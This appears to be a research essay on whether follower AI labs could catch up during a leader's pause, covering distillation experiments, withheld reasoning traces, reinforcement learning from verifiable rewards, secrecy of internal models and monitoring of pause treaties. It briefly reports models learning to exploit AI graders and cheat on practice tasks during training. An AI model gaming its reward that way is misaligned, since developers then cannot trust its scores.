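As long as the leader keeps advancing, both kinds of copying produce the same steady six-month lag, so an observer can't tell them apart by measuring it. They would differ only if the leader slowed down. A follower whose copying speed depends on the gap would slow as the gap narrowed, while a full-speed copier would keep its pace until it caught up.

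Economic theory offers a little support for slowing near parity. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) models a competitor that buys an incumbent's outputs and trains on them. Each extra batch of outputs improves the competitor's model less than the one before, and a competitor that learns only from the incumbent always stays below it in quality. Both are assumptions, though the paper bases the diminishing returns on how language models generally improve with more data. The diminishing returns also apply to buying more outputs, not to waiting longer, so a rich follower could buy the outputs quickly and still get close to the leader on schedule.

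The claim that a pause would stall followers is a much better reason to think they wouldn't overtake the leader, or not by much, than to think they wouldn't catch up. With gap-dependent copying, followers slow down but still close most of the gap within six months, and with full-speed copying they don't slow down until they have closed it. In both cases, only their own research can take them past the leader.

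### What changes the catch-up time

Policies that hold the follower back can give the leader more time, but usually not much. In Gan's full model, making the follower's own research 25% slower extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the growth of its research capacity, as tighter chip controls might, extends it to 13.3. Halving the rate of diffusion extends it the most, to 14.9, but this is also a larger cut, so diffusion is not inherently the better target. When the catch-up time is twice the lag, cutting either the follower's own research or diffusion by 10% adds about 0.6 months.

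These results assume that a follower who loses access to the leader's ideas does nothing to replace them. Gan also considers followers that copy less but make up for it with research of their own, so that all of them start six months behind and at the same speed. Diffusion then supplies less of their progress, and the catch-up time gets shorter:

| Homegrown share at the start | Catch-up time in months |
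|---|---|
| 19% (main scenario) | 12.0 |
| 39% | 9.1 |
| 59% | 7.6 |
| 100% | 6.0 |

A campaign against distillation makes a later pause safer for the leader if it only deprives followers of outputs. But it could backfire by pushing them to build research programmes that are just as productive, which would make a later pause more dangerous even though the visible lag hadn't changed.

A leader that slows down without halting needs a much smaller lead, because it only has to match the follower's own research to stay in front. In Gan's main scenario, it can do this by using 0.86% of its compute for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. The figure is low because the follower's own research is weak and because Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute. If the follower's own research ran at half the leader's full speed instead of 13% of it, the leader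 would need 12.5% of its compute under the same formula.

A leader can stay ahead during a long slowdown, but it uses up much of the time it would have had for a later pause. In the worked example with h = 0.2, the lead of a developer moving at half speed shrinks from six months towards 2.25 months and stays there. If the developer then has to stop completely, the follower draws level in 6.9 months, compared with 12.1 months if the lead were still six months.

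### When both sides pause

Gan mainly studies a pause that two countries agree to. While both comply, the capability gap between them stays the same, but both countries' stocks of chips keep growing. In the main scenario, compute doubles every six months. A follower that secretly restarts its research later in the pause has more compute, so it closes the gap faster. It needs 12 months if it cheats at the start, 8.6 months if it cheats after one year and 5.7 months if it cheats after two.

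Suppose inspectors take ten months to notice. At the start of the pause, the leader would then have two months to restart before the follower passes it. A year later, the follower would pass it before the inspectors noticed anything. The "clock" of the title refers to this shrinking margin, which can make a lead less useful every month even if the lead looks unchanged.

Gan then asks when both countries would find an agreement worth keeping. In the example, each gets a payoff of 2.5 from a mutual pause, before the cost of monitoring, and 1.0 from an open race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other side detects it too late, but 1.0, as in an open race, if the other side detects it in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%. As the catch-up time falls, keeping the chance that high requires more monitoring, and after month 18.9 the monitoring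 would cost each country more than it gained from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring moves this date to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. At the original cost, an agreement also fails from the start if the follower is six months behind and doesn't depend on copying.

Gan chose the values for the payoffs and the monitoring cost, so the dates are weak evidence of how long a real treaty could last. The fall in catch-up time is more robust, since doubling the assumed length of the takeoff from 18 months to 36 leaves the catch-up time after two years nearly the same.

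The model also assumes that being overtaken is a decisive loss, which is debatable. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader pauses for the full 36 months, the follower pulls ahead. But the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, because the follower has nobody left to copy and its own research is slow. The agreement needs protecting only if a country could do something decisive with a temporary lead.

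### Halting research, release or both

The calculations so far assume that the leader has released its best model. If it hasn't, it has a true lead, measured from its best internal model, and a public lead, measured from its best released one, and one can grow while the other shrinks.

The table below extends the worked example, with h = 0.2 and a six-month lead. The leader has no unreleased models at the start, and the follower learns only from released ones. A negative number means the follower is ahead.

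| What the leader does for 12 months | True lead, if copying slows near parity | Public lead, if copying slows near parity | True lead, if copying runs at full speed | Public lead, if copying runs at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops research and release | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Stops release, continues research | 12.0 | 0.0 | 10.8 | −1.2 |
| Continues release, halves research speed | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

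If the leader stops releasing models but continues its research, its true lead roughly doubles while its lead in public models disappears. Anyone who compared public models would report that the follower had caught up or moved ahead, when it was further behind than ever. If politicians relied on those comparisons, they might demand that the leader speed up.

Some evidence from outside AI development suggests that the kind of halt *America First* describes would hold followers back. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) compares phases in which everyone could see the best solution so far with phases in which nobody disclosed it. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many new records. In the paper's model, people with access to the best solution can keep making small improvements to it, while everyone else increasingly has to wait for a rare leap. But a competitor who can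 see a whole solution learns more than a customer who can only query a model, so withholding a model might have a smaller effect.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, that developers with small budgets eventually catch up unless progress shared across the field stops altogether. Catching up could become much slower if the leaders keep their algorithms and data to themselves.

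If spies or departing employees bring the follower everything it would otherwise have learned from releases, the true lead stays at six months instead of doubling. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against foreign governments, and warns that China could obtain superhuman AI right after an American company built it. It suggests that slowing research while rushing to improve security could give the United States a larger lead in superhuman AI than racing would.

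A leader that stops research must also decide whether to release the models it has kept private. Suppose its best internal model is three months ahead of its best public one, the follower is six months behind the public one, and copying slows near parity. If the leader keeps the internal model private, the follower takes 12.1 months to match the public model and another 15 to cover the last three months by its own research, or about 27 months in all. If the leader instead releases its remaining progress at the usual pace over the next three months, the follower keeps up with the releases and draws level after 15 months. In that case, the leader would not appear to the public to have paused until month three.

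The advantage of keeping the model private also depends on the homegrown share, h. The advantage is three months instead of 12 when h = 0.5, and zero when h = 1.

Companies have their own reasons to withhold models. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep more systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The most common reason, which came up in 12 interviews, was that releasing such a system would help competitors. Ten researchers mentioned that serving customers takes compute away from research, and six mentioned security or the spread of capabilities, including distillation.

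The main reason to expect release was money, which also came up in ten interviews. A startup founder said that laboratories need to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. One PhD student expected a compromise in which a company keeps its strongest model private and sells cheaper models distilled from it. The interviews show what some informed people expected, but they are not a representative survey, since only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part and many had written about self-improving AI or came through referrals.

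### What secrecy costs

Halting releases does little to reduce dangers inside the company, such as the internal test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A company can immediately use a withheld model to write code, run experiments and help train its successor.

Outsiders would also find it harder to notice problems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that when a public model misbehaves, people complain and the company often fixes it. Outsiders can't complain about an internal model they have never used, although it may shape every model the company releases later. The paper also finds that rules often exempt "research" but cover "deployment", without clearly separating the two. A company could therefore run much of its work on an internal model and still call that use research.

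*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the possibility that companies test internal models less thoroughly and run them with fewer safeguards, so that they discover weaknesses only after something has gone wrong. The paper calls this speculative because outsiders know so little about internal models. That lack of information would also be a drawback if a leader stopped releasing models to gain time for safety work, because the public would have to take the company's word for how it was using the time.

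Companies could give up some of this secrecy without giving rivals anything to train on. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers have no standard procedure for reporting on internal models, and proposes that they disclose what the models can do, what they use them for, what safeguards they apply and who is in charge. Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured some form of transparency. Rivals who read a report on a model's abilities would still learn what is possible, which was much of what DeepSeek learned from o1, but they would not get millions of answers to copy.

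The AI Futures Project also suggests reversing the usual order of release. Under one of its proposals, a company would have to wait at least some months, perhaps nine, after training a model before using it for AI research. The public would then probably get new models before the company's own researchers could use them, and would have time to find their faults. If the rule applied only in the United States, foreign followers would probably get the models early too, and could distil them or use them for research while the company that built them was still waiting.

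## What a student model gains from a stronger model's answers

Training experiments show how much one round of copying costs and how close it brings the student to its teacher, but they can't directly measure how fast a follower copies a leader.

### Distillation step by step

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, went through the whole procedure on a very small scale:

1. Choose the prompts. The researchers gathered 59,029 questions, more than half of them mathematics problems from websites.
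2. Collect the teacher's work. They sent each question to one of Google's Gemini models and saved its answer and its reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer.
3. Filter. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that two weaker models could already solve, then picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring long traces.
4. Fine-tune the student, which means training an existing model a little further. Theirs was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). If the student gives the teacher's next word a probability p, its error on that word is −log p, which is 2.3 at p = 0.1 and 0.1 at p = 0.9. Training reduces this error over the whole trace. It took 26 minutes on 16 chips.
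5. Test the student on new questions. On the 2024 AIME, a set of 30 problems from an American contest for strong high-school students, its score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when the researchers made it keep thinking after it tried to stop. The teacher scored 60.0%, which is one more problem.

Developers usually also discard traces that end in a wrong answer, a step that *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) includes in its standard description of the method. Muennighoff and colleagues kept these traces, and their automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the answers correct. The student improved anyway, so it was probably learning how to work through a problem more than learning solutions. Picking 1,000 examples in simpler ways, such as at random, lowered AIME scores by about 30 points on average, while training on all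 59,000 brought no substantial gain.

In its original form, distillation trained the student to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word. These probabilities are more informative than the single word the teacher chose, but companies that sell access to closed models generally don't reveal them, so a rival copying one has to work from the text the model produces.

### When the teacher hides its reasoning

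OpenAI, Google and Anthropic typically show customers only a final answer and a short summary of the reasoning. They withhold the full reasoning trace, which is the most useful part for training a student model. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 74.9% on grade-school word problems after training on full traces, and 6.1% after training on answers alone. On harder mathematics, the scores were 44.2% and 10.4%.

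*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) compares ways of training a student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, on the output of DeepSeek's R1. Before this training, the student scored 28.3% on a set of hard physics, chemistry and mathematics questions. It scored 43.7% after training on R1's full reasoning traces, but only 21.6% after training on answers alone and 24.0% after training on answers with summaries, perhaps because these taught it to skip the working.

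Followers can still learn from the answers of a leader that hides its reasoning traces, though those answers are less useful without the traces. Without using R1's traces, Zhang and colleagues got the student to 36.3%, recovering about three fifths of the difference between summaries and full traces.

### From ChatGPT imitators to distilled reasoning models

In early 2023 several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training student models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of imitation data, much of it conversations that users had posted online. The students picked up ChatGPT's confident, orderly style but not its accuracy. Crowd workers rated about 70%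 of the best student's outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students trained on the posted conversations did no better than before, and sometimes worse, however much data the researchers added.

Narrow imitation worked much better. Training on about 6,000 question-and-answer examples about facts from Wikipedia brought a student close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that kind of question. Using a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should build better base models instead of imitating stronger ones.

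By January 2025 base models had improved a lot, and some teachers wrote out long reasoning traces. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had fine-tuned six smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems. For the reasoning problems it took several attempts at each and kept only the correct ones. DeepSeek owned the teacher, so it had full access to the traces. The table shows the Qwen students, with percentages of questions solved:

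| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
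| Reinforcement learning only, 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The table's strongest evidence that a frontier ability could spread to small models within weeks is in mathematics, though many people took the results as proof of the general claim. The smallest student easily beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on the AIME, where GPT-4o scored 9.3%, but was 16 points behind it on the science questions. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) likewise warns that distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their developers aim at and less well in general. For instance, OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tasks that involve recalling a lot of knowledge.

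The last row shows DeepSeek's attempt to reach the same level without a teacher, by giving the 32-billion-parameter base model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The resulting model did worse than the distilled one on every test. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the economical choice for small models, but that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

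Other comparisons disagree about whether distillation or reinforcement learning works better. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that training on even a small number of distilled examples can beat reinforcement learning from the same base model. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite for Qwen2.5-32B, where the best reinforcement-learning model averaged 93.6% on a set of reasoning tests and the model distilled from R1 averaged 91.4%. A second reinforcement-learning model averaged only 85.1%, so the result depends heavily on how well the developer does the reinforcement learning.

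DeepSeek's accounts also give a rough idea of what a copier saves. At $2 per chip-hour, training R1 cost about $294,000, including $10,000 to create the fine-tuning data. That total excludes the cost of the base model and the earlier experiments. A few hundred thousand dollars is very little to a large AI company, so a copier probably saves more by not having to repeat research, such as DeepSeek's work on two other approaches that it gave up on.

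### How much the student already knew

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained the same Qwen model that Muennighoff and colleagues used, on just 817 examples, and raised its AIME score from 16.5% to 57.1%. Muennighoff and colleagues measured 26.7% on the same exam for the model before this extra training, so differences of a few points between papers mean little. Preparing the 817 examples took more work than their number suggests, because the team selected the problems from tens of millions of candidates, used R1 and other strong models to find the hard ones, and took some of the solutions from human experts.

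They then gave the same examples to Qwen1.5-32B, an older model of the same size and design, originally trained on poorer data. It reached only 10.0% on the AIME. Ye and colleagues infer that the examples mostly draw out abilities a model already has from pretraining, its first stage of training. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the *s1* result in the same way, describing reasoning ability as "latent in pretrained weights".

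*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) measured the share of problems that student models with up to 4 billion parameters could solve at least once in many attempts before distillation. In all 27 comparisons, the distilled student's success rate on a single attempt stayed below that share. Distillation had made the students more reliable at things they could already sometimes do. The smallest students still scored far below the teacher, and some reached a tenth of its score or less on the 2026 AIME.

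These results are mostly bad news for a leader considering a pause. If a thousand good examples are enough to draw out a new way of reasoning, a follower can copy it almost at once, and a later pause won't prevent that. It also means that much of the student's ability comes from its base model, which a capable follower can build without the leader. But these experiments start with an existing base model. If its developer trained it partly on text from stronger models, the follower depends on the leader for more than the thousand examples.

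### Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

Ye and colleagues' student model also improved on kinds of problems it hadn't been trained on. Its score on PhD-level science questions rose from 48.0% to 66.7%, and on a Chinese mathematics contest from 27.3% to 75.4%, although the training examples contained no Chinese problems.

One explanation is that students reuse what they learned from the teacher. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces individual steps in a distilled model's reasoning. If the teacher assigns a step a much higher probability than the student did before distillation, the step probably came from the teacher. Distilled models produced such steps on unseen test problems, and these steps tended to accompany correct answers.

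Other experiments found that the gains can be narrow. *Probing to Refine* (2026) reports that distilled models struggle more than their teachers with unfamiliar variations of a problem. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, full traces from R1 raised a Llama student's mathematics score from 42.1% to 59.6% but lowered its programming score from 13.1% to about 10%. A teacher's weaknesses can also carry over to its student. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), researchers specialised a science model so heavily that it got much worse at other tasks. Its student made the largest gains on the specialised task but had the same losses elsewhere.

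A stronger model isn't always a better teacher. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many teachers with many students and found that teachers with 235 and 671 billion parameters often produced worse students than one with 32 billion. R1 barely improved a student with 3 billion parameters. In Benhabib and Spiegel's data, countries far behind the technological leader had similar difficulty learning from it.

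### Long agent tasks

Most of these tests use short questions with a single right answer. But customers increasingly use models as agents, which work through long tasks by running commands and editing files. *Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) is a test of distillation on this kind of work, done at the chip company NVIDIA. The researchers collected 207,489 records of two open models trying to fix problems in real software projects, then trained student models with 30 billion parameters on those records.

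The best student's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real bugs, rose from 51.6% to 61.7%, while the stronger teacher scored 80.2%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the student rose from 28.4% to 36.8%, while the teacher scored 55.4%. On both tests the student closed only about a third of the gap, even with far more data than *s1* or *LIMO* used. The student's score also depended on the software that connects it to the project. On a test in several programming languages, it scored 57.1% with one such program and 48.4% with another, where it got stuck in loops in 5 to 10% of cases.

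Selecting training records more carefully may also help. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) reports gains of up to 10.8 points over ordinary filtering, using only 1,800 selected records.

Ahmad and colleagues' results also complicate the finding about hidden reasoning. The researchers trained the same coding model separately on records from two teachers, one that wrote out its reasoning before acting and one that only acted. The student trained on the records without reasoning scored higher, 60.6% against 56.3%, even though those records came from the weaker teacher. The two sets differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that reasoning traces are useless for agents. But the commands and edits also show in detail how to do the task, and a customer who runs an agent on its own computers can usually see them. Hiding the reasoning may therefore protect a leader less in agent work than in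 mathematics.

### Students that pass their teachers

According to *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier research shows that distillation "imposes a performance ceiling on the student". If a student is trained only to predict what its teacher would write, nothing in its training corrects the teacher's errors. But most distillation also uses some information from outside the teacher. Even discarding the teacher's wrong answers leaves the student with better examples than the teacher's average output.

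Students can outperform their teachers when they get enough of this extra information. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher's probabilities show where to change them. *Dr. OPD* (2026) tested this with a teacher of 4 billion parameters and a student of 1.7 billion. With plain imitation, the student remained well behind the teacher. The student outperformed the teacher on average in mathematics when the method also checked whether each attempt had succeeded and used the result to decide which of the teacher's corrections to follow more closely. Students the same size as their teacher also outperformed it, even though the teacher had received extra reinforcement learning.

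*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports a similar result with another modified method. A student with 8 billion parameters averaged 76.1% on six tests, while its 30-billion-parameter teacher averaged 73.8%. The same student averaged about 65.7% after plain on-policy distillation. The size difference is a little misleading, because the teacher uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each word.

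Both methods need access to the teacher's probabilities, which a rival can get from an open-weight model but usually not from a closed one. A rival that has trained a model on a closed model's text could still apply its own reinforcement learning afterward. DeepSeek left that stage out for its distilled models and said adding it could improve them substantially.

At one time Anthropic's best model was a version of Claude Sonnet, which ranked above the larger Claude Opus. Interconnects attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus inside the company. It concludes that Chinese models could in principle pass American ones in the same way, though it thinks this unlikely. A foreign rival would lack the full access Anthropic had to both models and all the research behind them.

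None of these students surpassed the best model of its time by copying it. The students in *Dr. OPD* and *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* outperformed small teachers on tasks that larger models could already do better. Their developers could use existing methods, problem sets and base models. The experiments are therefore good evidence about the cost of reaching a known level, but not about whether a follower could surpass the leader.

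The experiments also cover only one generation of models, while a laboratory has to produce a new one every few months. To estimate a follower's homegrown share, researchers could give two equally equipped teams the same teacher, then let only one of them use newer teachers as they came out. If the team limited to the original teacher kept improving its models nearly as fast over several generations, the homegrown share would be high. Flaws that students inherit might build up from one generation to the next, or the team's own reinforcement learning might correct them. A teacher's outputs help least with reinforcement learning. Interconnects points out that most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating the student's own attempts, which another model's attempts can't replace.

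## Whether reasoning can be learned without a stronger model

At least two developers report building a reasoning model without copying a stronger model's reasoning traces. DeepSeek did so in January 2025 with R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a later attempt. Both used reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. This matters because a follower that could build reasoning models only by copying the leader's traces would stall once it ran out of them.

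### How a model learns from its own attempts

In DeepSeek's version, one round of practice on a question has four steps:

1. The model writes 16 attempts. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program checks the answers. In the simple scheme that Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes, a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
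3. The program works out each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes the words in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the words in the others less likely. A cap keeps any single update from changing the model too much.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. Each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87. If all 16 are wrong, they all have an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and one that solves it once in 1,000 tries has a 1.6% chance. Worked examples given to the model before reinforcement learning, called cold-start data, can raise these odds.

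The model has to learn from its own attempts because the method compares how likely the model is to write each word now with how likely it was when it made the attempt. That comparison is of little use for text the model would almost never have written. Microsoft AI discards even its own model's attempts if the version that wrote them is more than 40 training steps behind the current one. A leader's outputs can therefore get a follower's model started, but they can't replace training on that model's own attempts.

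### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, its own model with 671 billion parameters, which it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text but not yet fine-tuned. It used a short prompt to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, in separate marked sections. It rewarded the model for a correct answer and, with equal weight, for keeping to this layout. DeepSeek did not use a second AI model to grade the reasoning, because in its experience models learn to exploit such graders.

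Training took 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. It used 512 chips for about eight days and cost roughly $202,000 at $2 per chip-hour, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2% with single answers.

The model's reasoning also got longer during training. It began to go back over its work, and after step 8,000 it often wrote "wait" before doing so. DeepSeek had given it no worked examples of this. Some of the late improvement came at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt. Scores and answer lengths both jumped after that change.

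R1-Zero was a poor product. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. It scored 46.6% on a test of following precise instructions, while the finished R1 scored 83.3%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares general-purpose answers, R1-Zero scored 24.7% and R1 scored 87.6%.

DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand "cold-start" examples. It collected R1-Zero's correct solutions, paid people to rewrite some of them in a natural style, had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite more in the same way, then had people check the results. DeepSeek says it did this mainly to improve the experience for users. At first the new model was worse at mathematics than R1-Zero. It scored 59.0% on the AIME after fine-tuning on the examples, 74.0% after reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning, and 79.8% at the end of training. On PhD-level science questions, R1-Zero scored higher than even the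 finished R1, 75.8% to 71.5%. The cold-start data made R1's reasoning readable, but R1-Zero had already learned to reason without it, and the examples came from DeepSeek's own models.

### What the base model had already read

A model can learn from a stronger one without anyone intending it, because people post AI-written answers online and developers train on web pages. DeepSeek says it added no synthetic data to V3-Base's training text, but acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models and that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. The training text also included a lot of worked mathematics and code.

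This text dates from July 2024 or earlier, two months before OpenAI released o1, so V3-Base can't have learned o1's way of reasoning from it. Any AI-written text in it came from older chat models such as GPT-4o, which scored 9.3% on the same AIME. Copying such models could have helped R1-Zero get started, but it can hardly account for a score of 77.9%.

DeepSeek also repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024. After about 10,000 steps, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, which didn't exist when Alibaba trained the model. Alibaba's own fine-tuned version scored 7.9% and 4.6%. These gains are much smaller than R1-Zero's, but they make it less likely that R1-Zero depended on leaked reasoning traces. They don't rule out help from older chat models.

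Other replications show that the starting model matters. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek reached 47.0%. Its early attempts with two general-purpose models of 7 and 16 billion parameters failed because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. DeepSeek concluded that the method needs a sufficiently large base model. But Qwen2-Math-7B did improve, so a small model may also work if it has had enough mathematical training.

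### Microsoft's attempt in 2026

Accidental copying is harder to avoid now that reasoning traces from R1 and its successors are all over the web. Microsoft tried to keep them out of the training data for MAI-Thinking-1, a model with about a trillion parameters. It trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, used no text generated by language models, and excluded Hugging Face and similar sites. It also ran a detector of AI-written text on web pages and removed sites that contained a lot of it. Microsoft AI says reinforcement learning then began from a model that had not been trained on any reasoning traces.

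The finished model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 75% for R1. It scored 52.8% on SWE-bench Pro, the harder of the two software repair tests. Microsoft considers it competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of tests.

The training text probably contained more AI-written material than Microsoft hoped. Some of its web pages date from as late as September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released R1, and no detector catches all AI-written text. More than half of the training text was code, some of it from as late as June 2025. The filters that Microsoft lists for code remove files produced by ordinary software tools, but not code that people wrote with AI assistants. Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, is also moderately sceptical that Microsoft removed every reasoning trace.

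Microsoft didn't use a teacher's reasoning traces, but it still relied on other developers' models and research. It used Alibaba's Qwen models to sort web pages, language models to prepare and check practice problems, and DeepSeek's published training method and prompt to start the reinforcement learning. That research is already public, so followers would still have it if the leader paused.

### Whether practice adds new abilities

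The scores don't show whether R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 77.9% by learning to solve problems it couldn't solve before or by becoming reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. If the base model had a 15.6% chance on every AIME problem, it would solve 93% of them at least once in 16 attempts. Its real successes were surely concentrated on the easier problems, but a model with a low average on single attempts can still be able to solve many of the problems when given more attempts.

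DeepSeek's explanation is closer to the second possibility. DeepSeek says that V3-Base could already produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning identified the good ones and made them more common. The failures with smaller models fit this explanation, because training has nothing to reinforce if the model never produces a good solution.

Microsoft's procedure suggests how practice might still take a model further. It keeps a problem for training only while the model solves it in 10% to 80% of attempts. As the model improves, easy problems drop out and harder ones enter that range. A model could in this way work up to problems it had almost no chance of solving at the beginning.

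Microsoft AI reports improvement over thousands of steps, with each doubling of training adding roughly the same amount. Returns that diminish this quickly put a follower with few chips at a disadvantage. The follower needs a better base model if practice mostly brings out abilities the model already has, or more practice if practice adds new ones. Either would take compute, but neither would make the follower dependent on a leader's traces.

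### The case that losing American models would do little harm

In June 2026 Millidge argued that cutting Chinese laboratories off from American models would not slow them much. In his account, they use distilled data mainly to give a model a good start, and the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A laboratory without that data could have its model attempt each problem many times, fine-tune it on the attempts that worked, and repeat. This takes more compute but doesn't require a stronger model. Millidge also thinks getting started is rarely the main difficulty. The harder problems are building enough varied practice tasks, stopping the model from cheating on them, and keeping the training stable, none of which a rival's answers solve.

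Human experts could supply the starting examples instead. American developers already pay specialists, through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, to solve problems and write down their reasoning. China also has many such specialists. Millidge believes Chinese laboratories copy models because it is cheaper and less trouble than managing people. His company, Zyphra, does the same, so he knows the practice first-hand but also has some interest in playing down its importance.

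After visiting most of the leading Chinese laboratories, the investor and writer Kevin Xu comes to a similar conclusion in *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (2026). If distillation became impossible, he expects a Chinese data industry to meet the demand, much as an American one did. He predicts a "temporary setback" for some laboratories. The independent ones would suffer most, because large technology companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have valuable data of their own.

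Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, agrees that developers can't get broad reasoning ability from copying alone and need large-scale reinforcement learning. But he considers distilled data more useful than Millidge does. Epoch AI cites his judgement that 100 billion tokens from Claude, about as much as the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained, could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training.

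Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* points out that strong open-weight models can now serve as teachers in place of Claude or GPT. Some American companies already do this. According to the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the startup Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently, then used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the fine-tuning. A Chinese laboratory that lost access to American models could do the same. But if Kimi itself learned from American models, the laboratory would still be learning partly from them, and open-weight teachers might improve more slowly once their developers lost access too.

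Millidge's argument is strongest for mathematics and programming contests, where a computer can check answers quickly. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long. R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, not much above the 42.0% of DeepSeek-V3, which is built on the same base model. Writing and open-ended questions have no reliable automatic check. For some of these tasks, DeepSeek used examples made by people. It used an AI grader's scores as a reward only in the last 400 training steps, since longer training taught the model to exploit the grader. A stronger model's answers are more useful here, and the alternative is to pay a lot of people.

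Microsoft has since done this kind of training on software tasks at a large scale. It began with 102 million proposed code changes from public projects and ended with 265,617 usable practice tasks. An AI agent did much of the work, setting up the software for each task and rewriting unclear instructions. Millidge's argument leaves out that a laboratory cut off from the best models would lose this help too, unless an open-weight model could do the work nearly as well.

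### Knowing that something works

A leader can also help followers just by succeeding. Suppose a laboratory thinks a new method has a 20% chance of working. Trying it makes sense only if success would be worth more than five times the cost. Once a competitor has shown that the method works, the attempt makes sense if success is worth a little more than the cost, provided the laboratory is confident it can work out the details.

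Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile and gives two examples. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months, with little public information to work from. Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1, some using several times less compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

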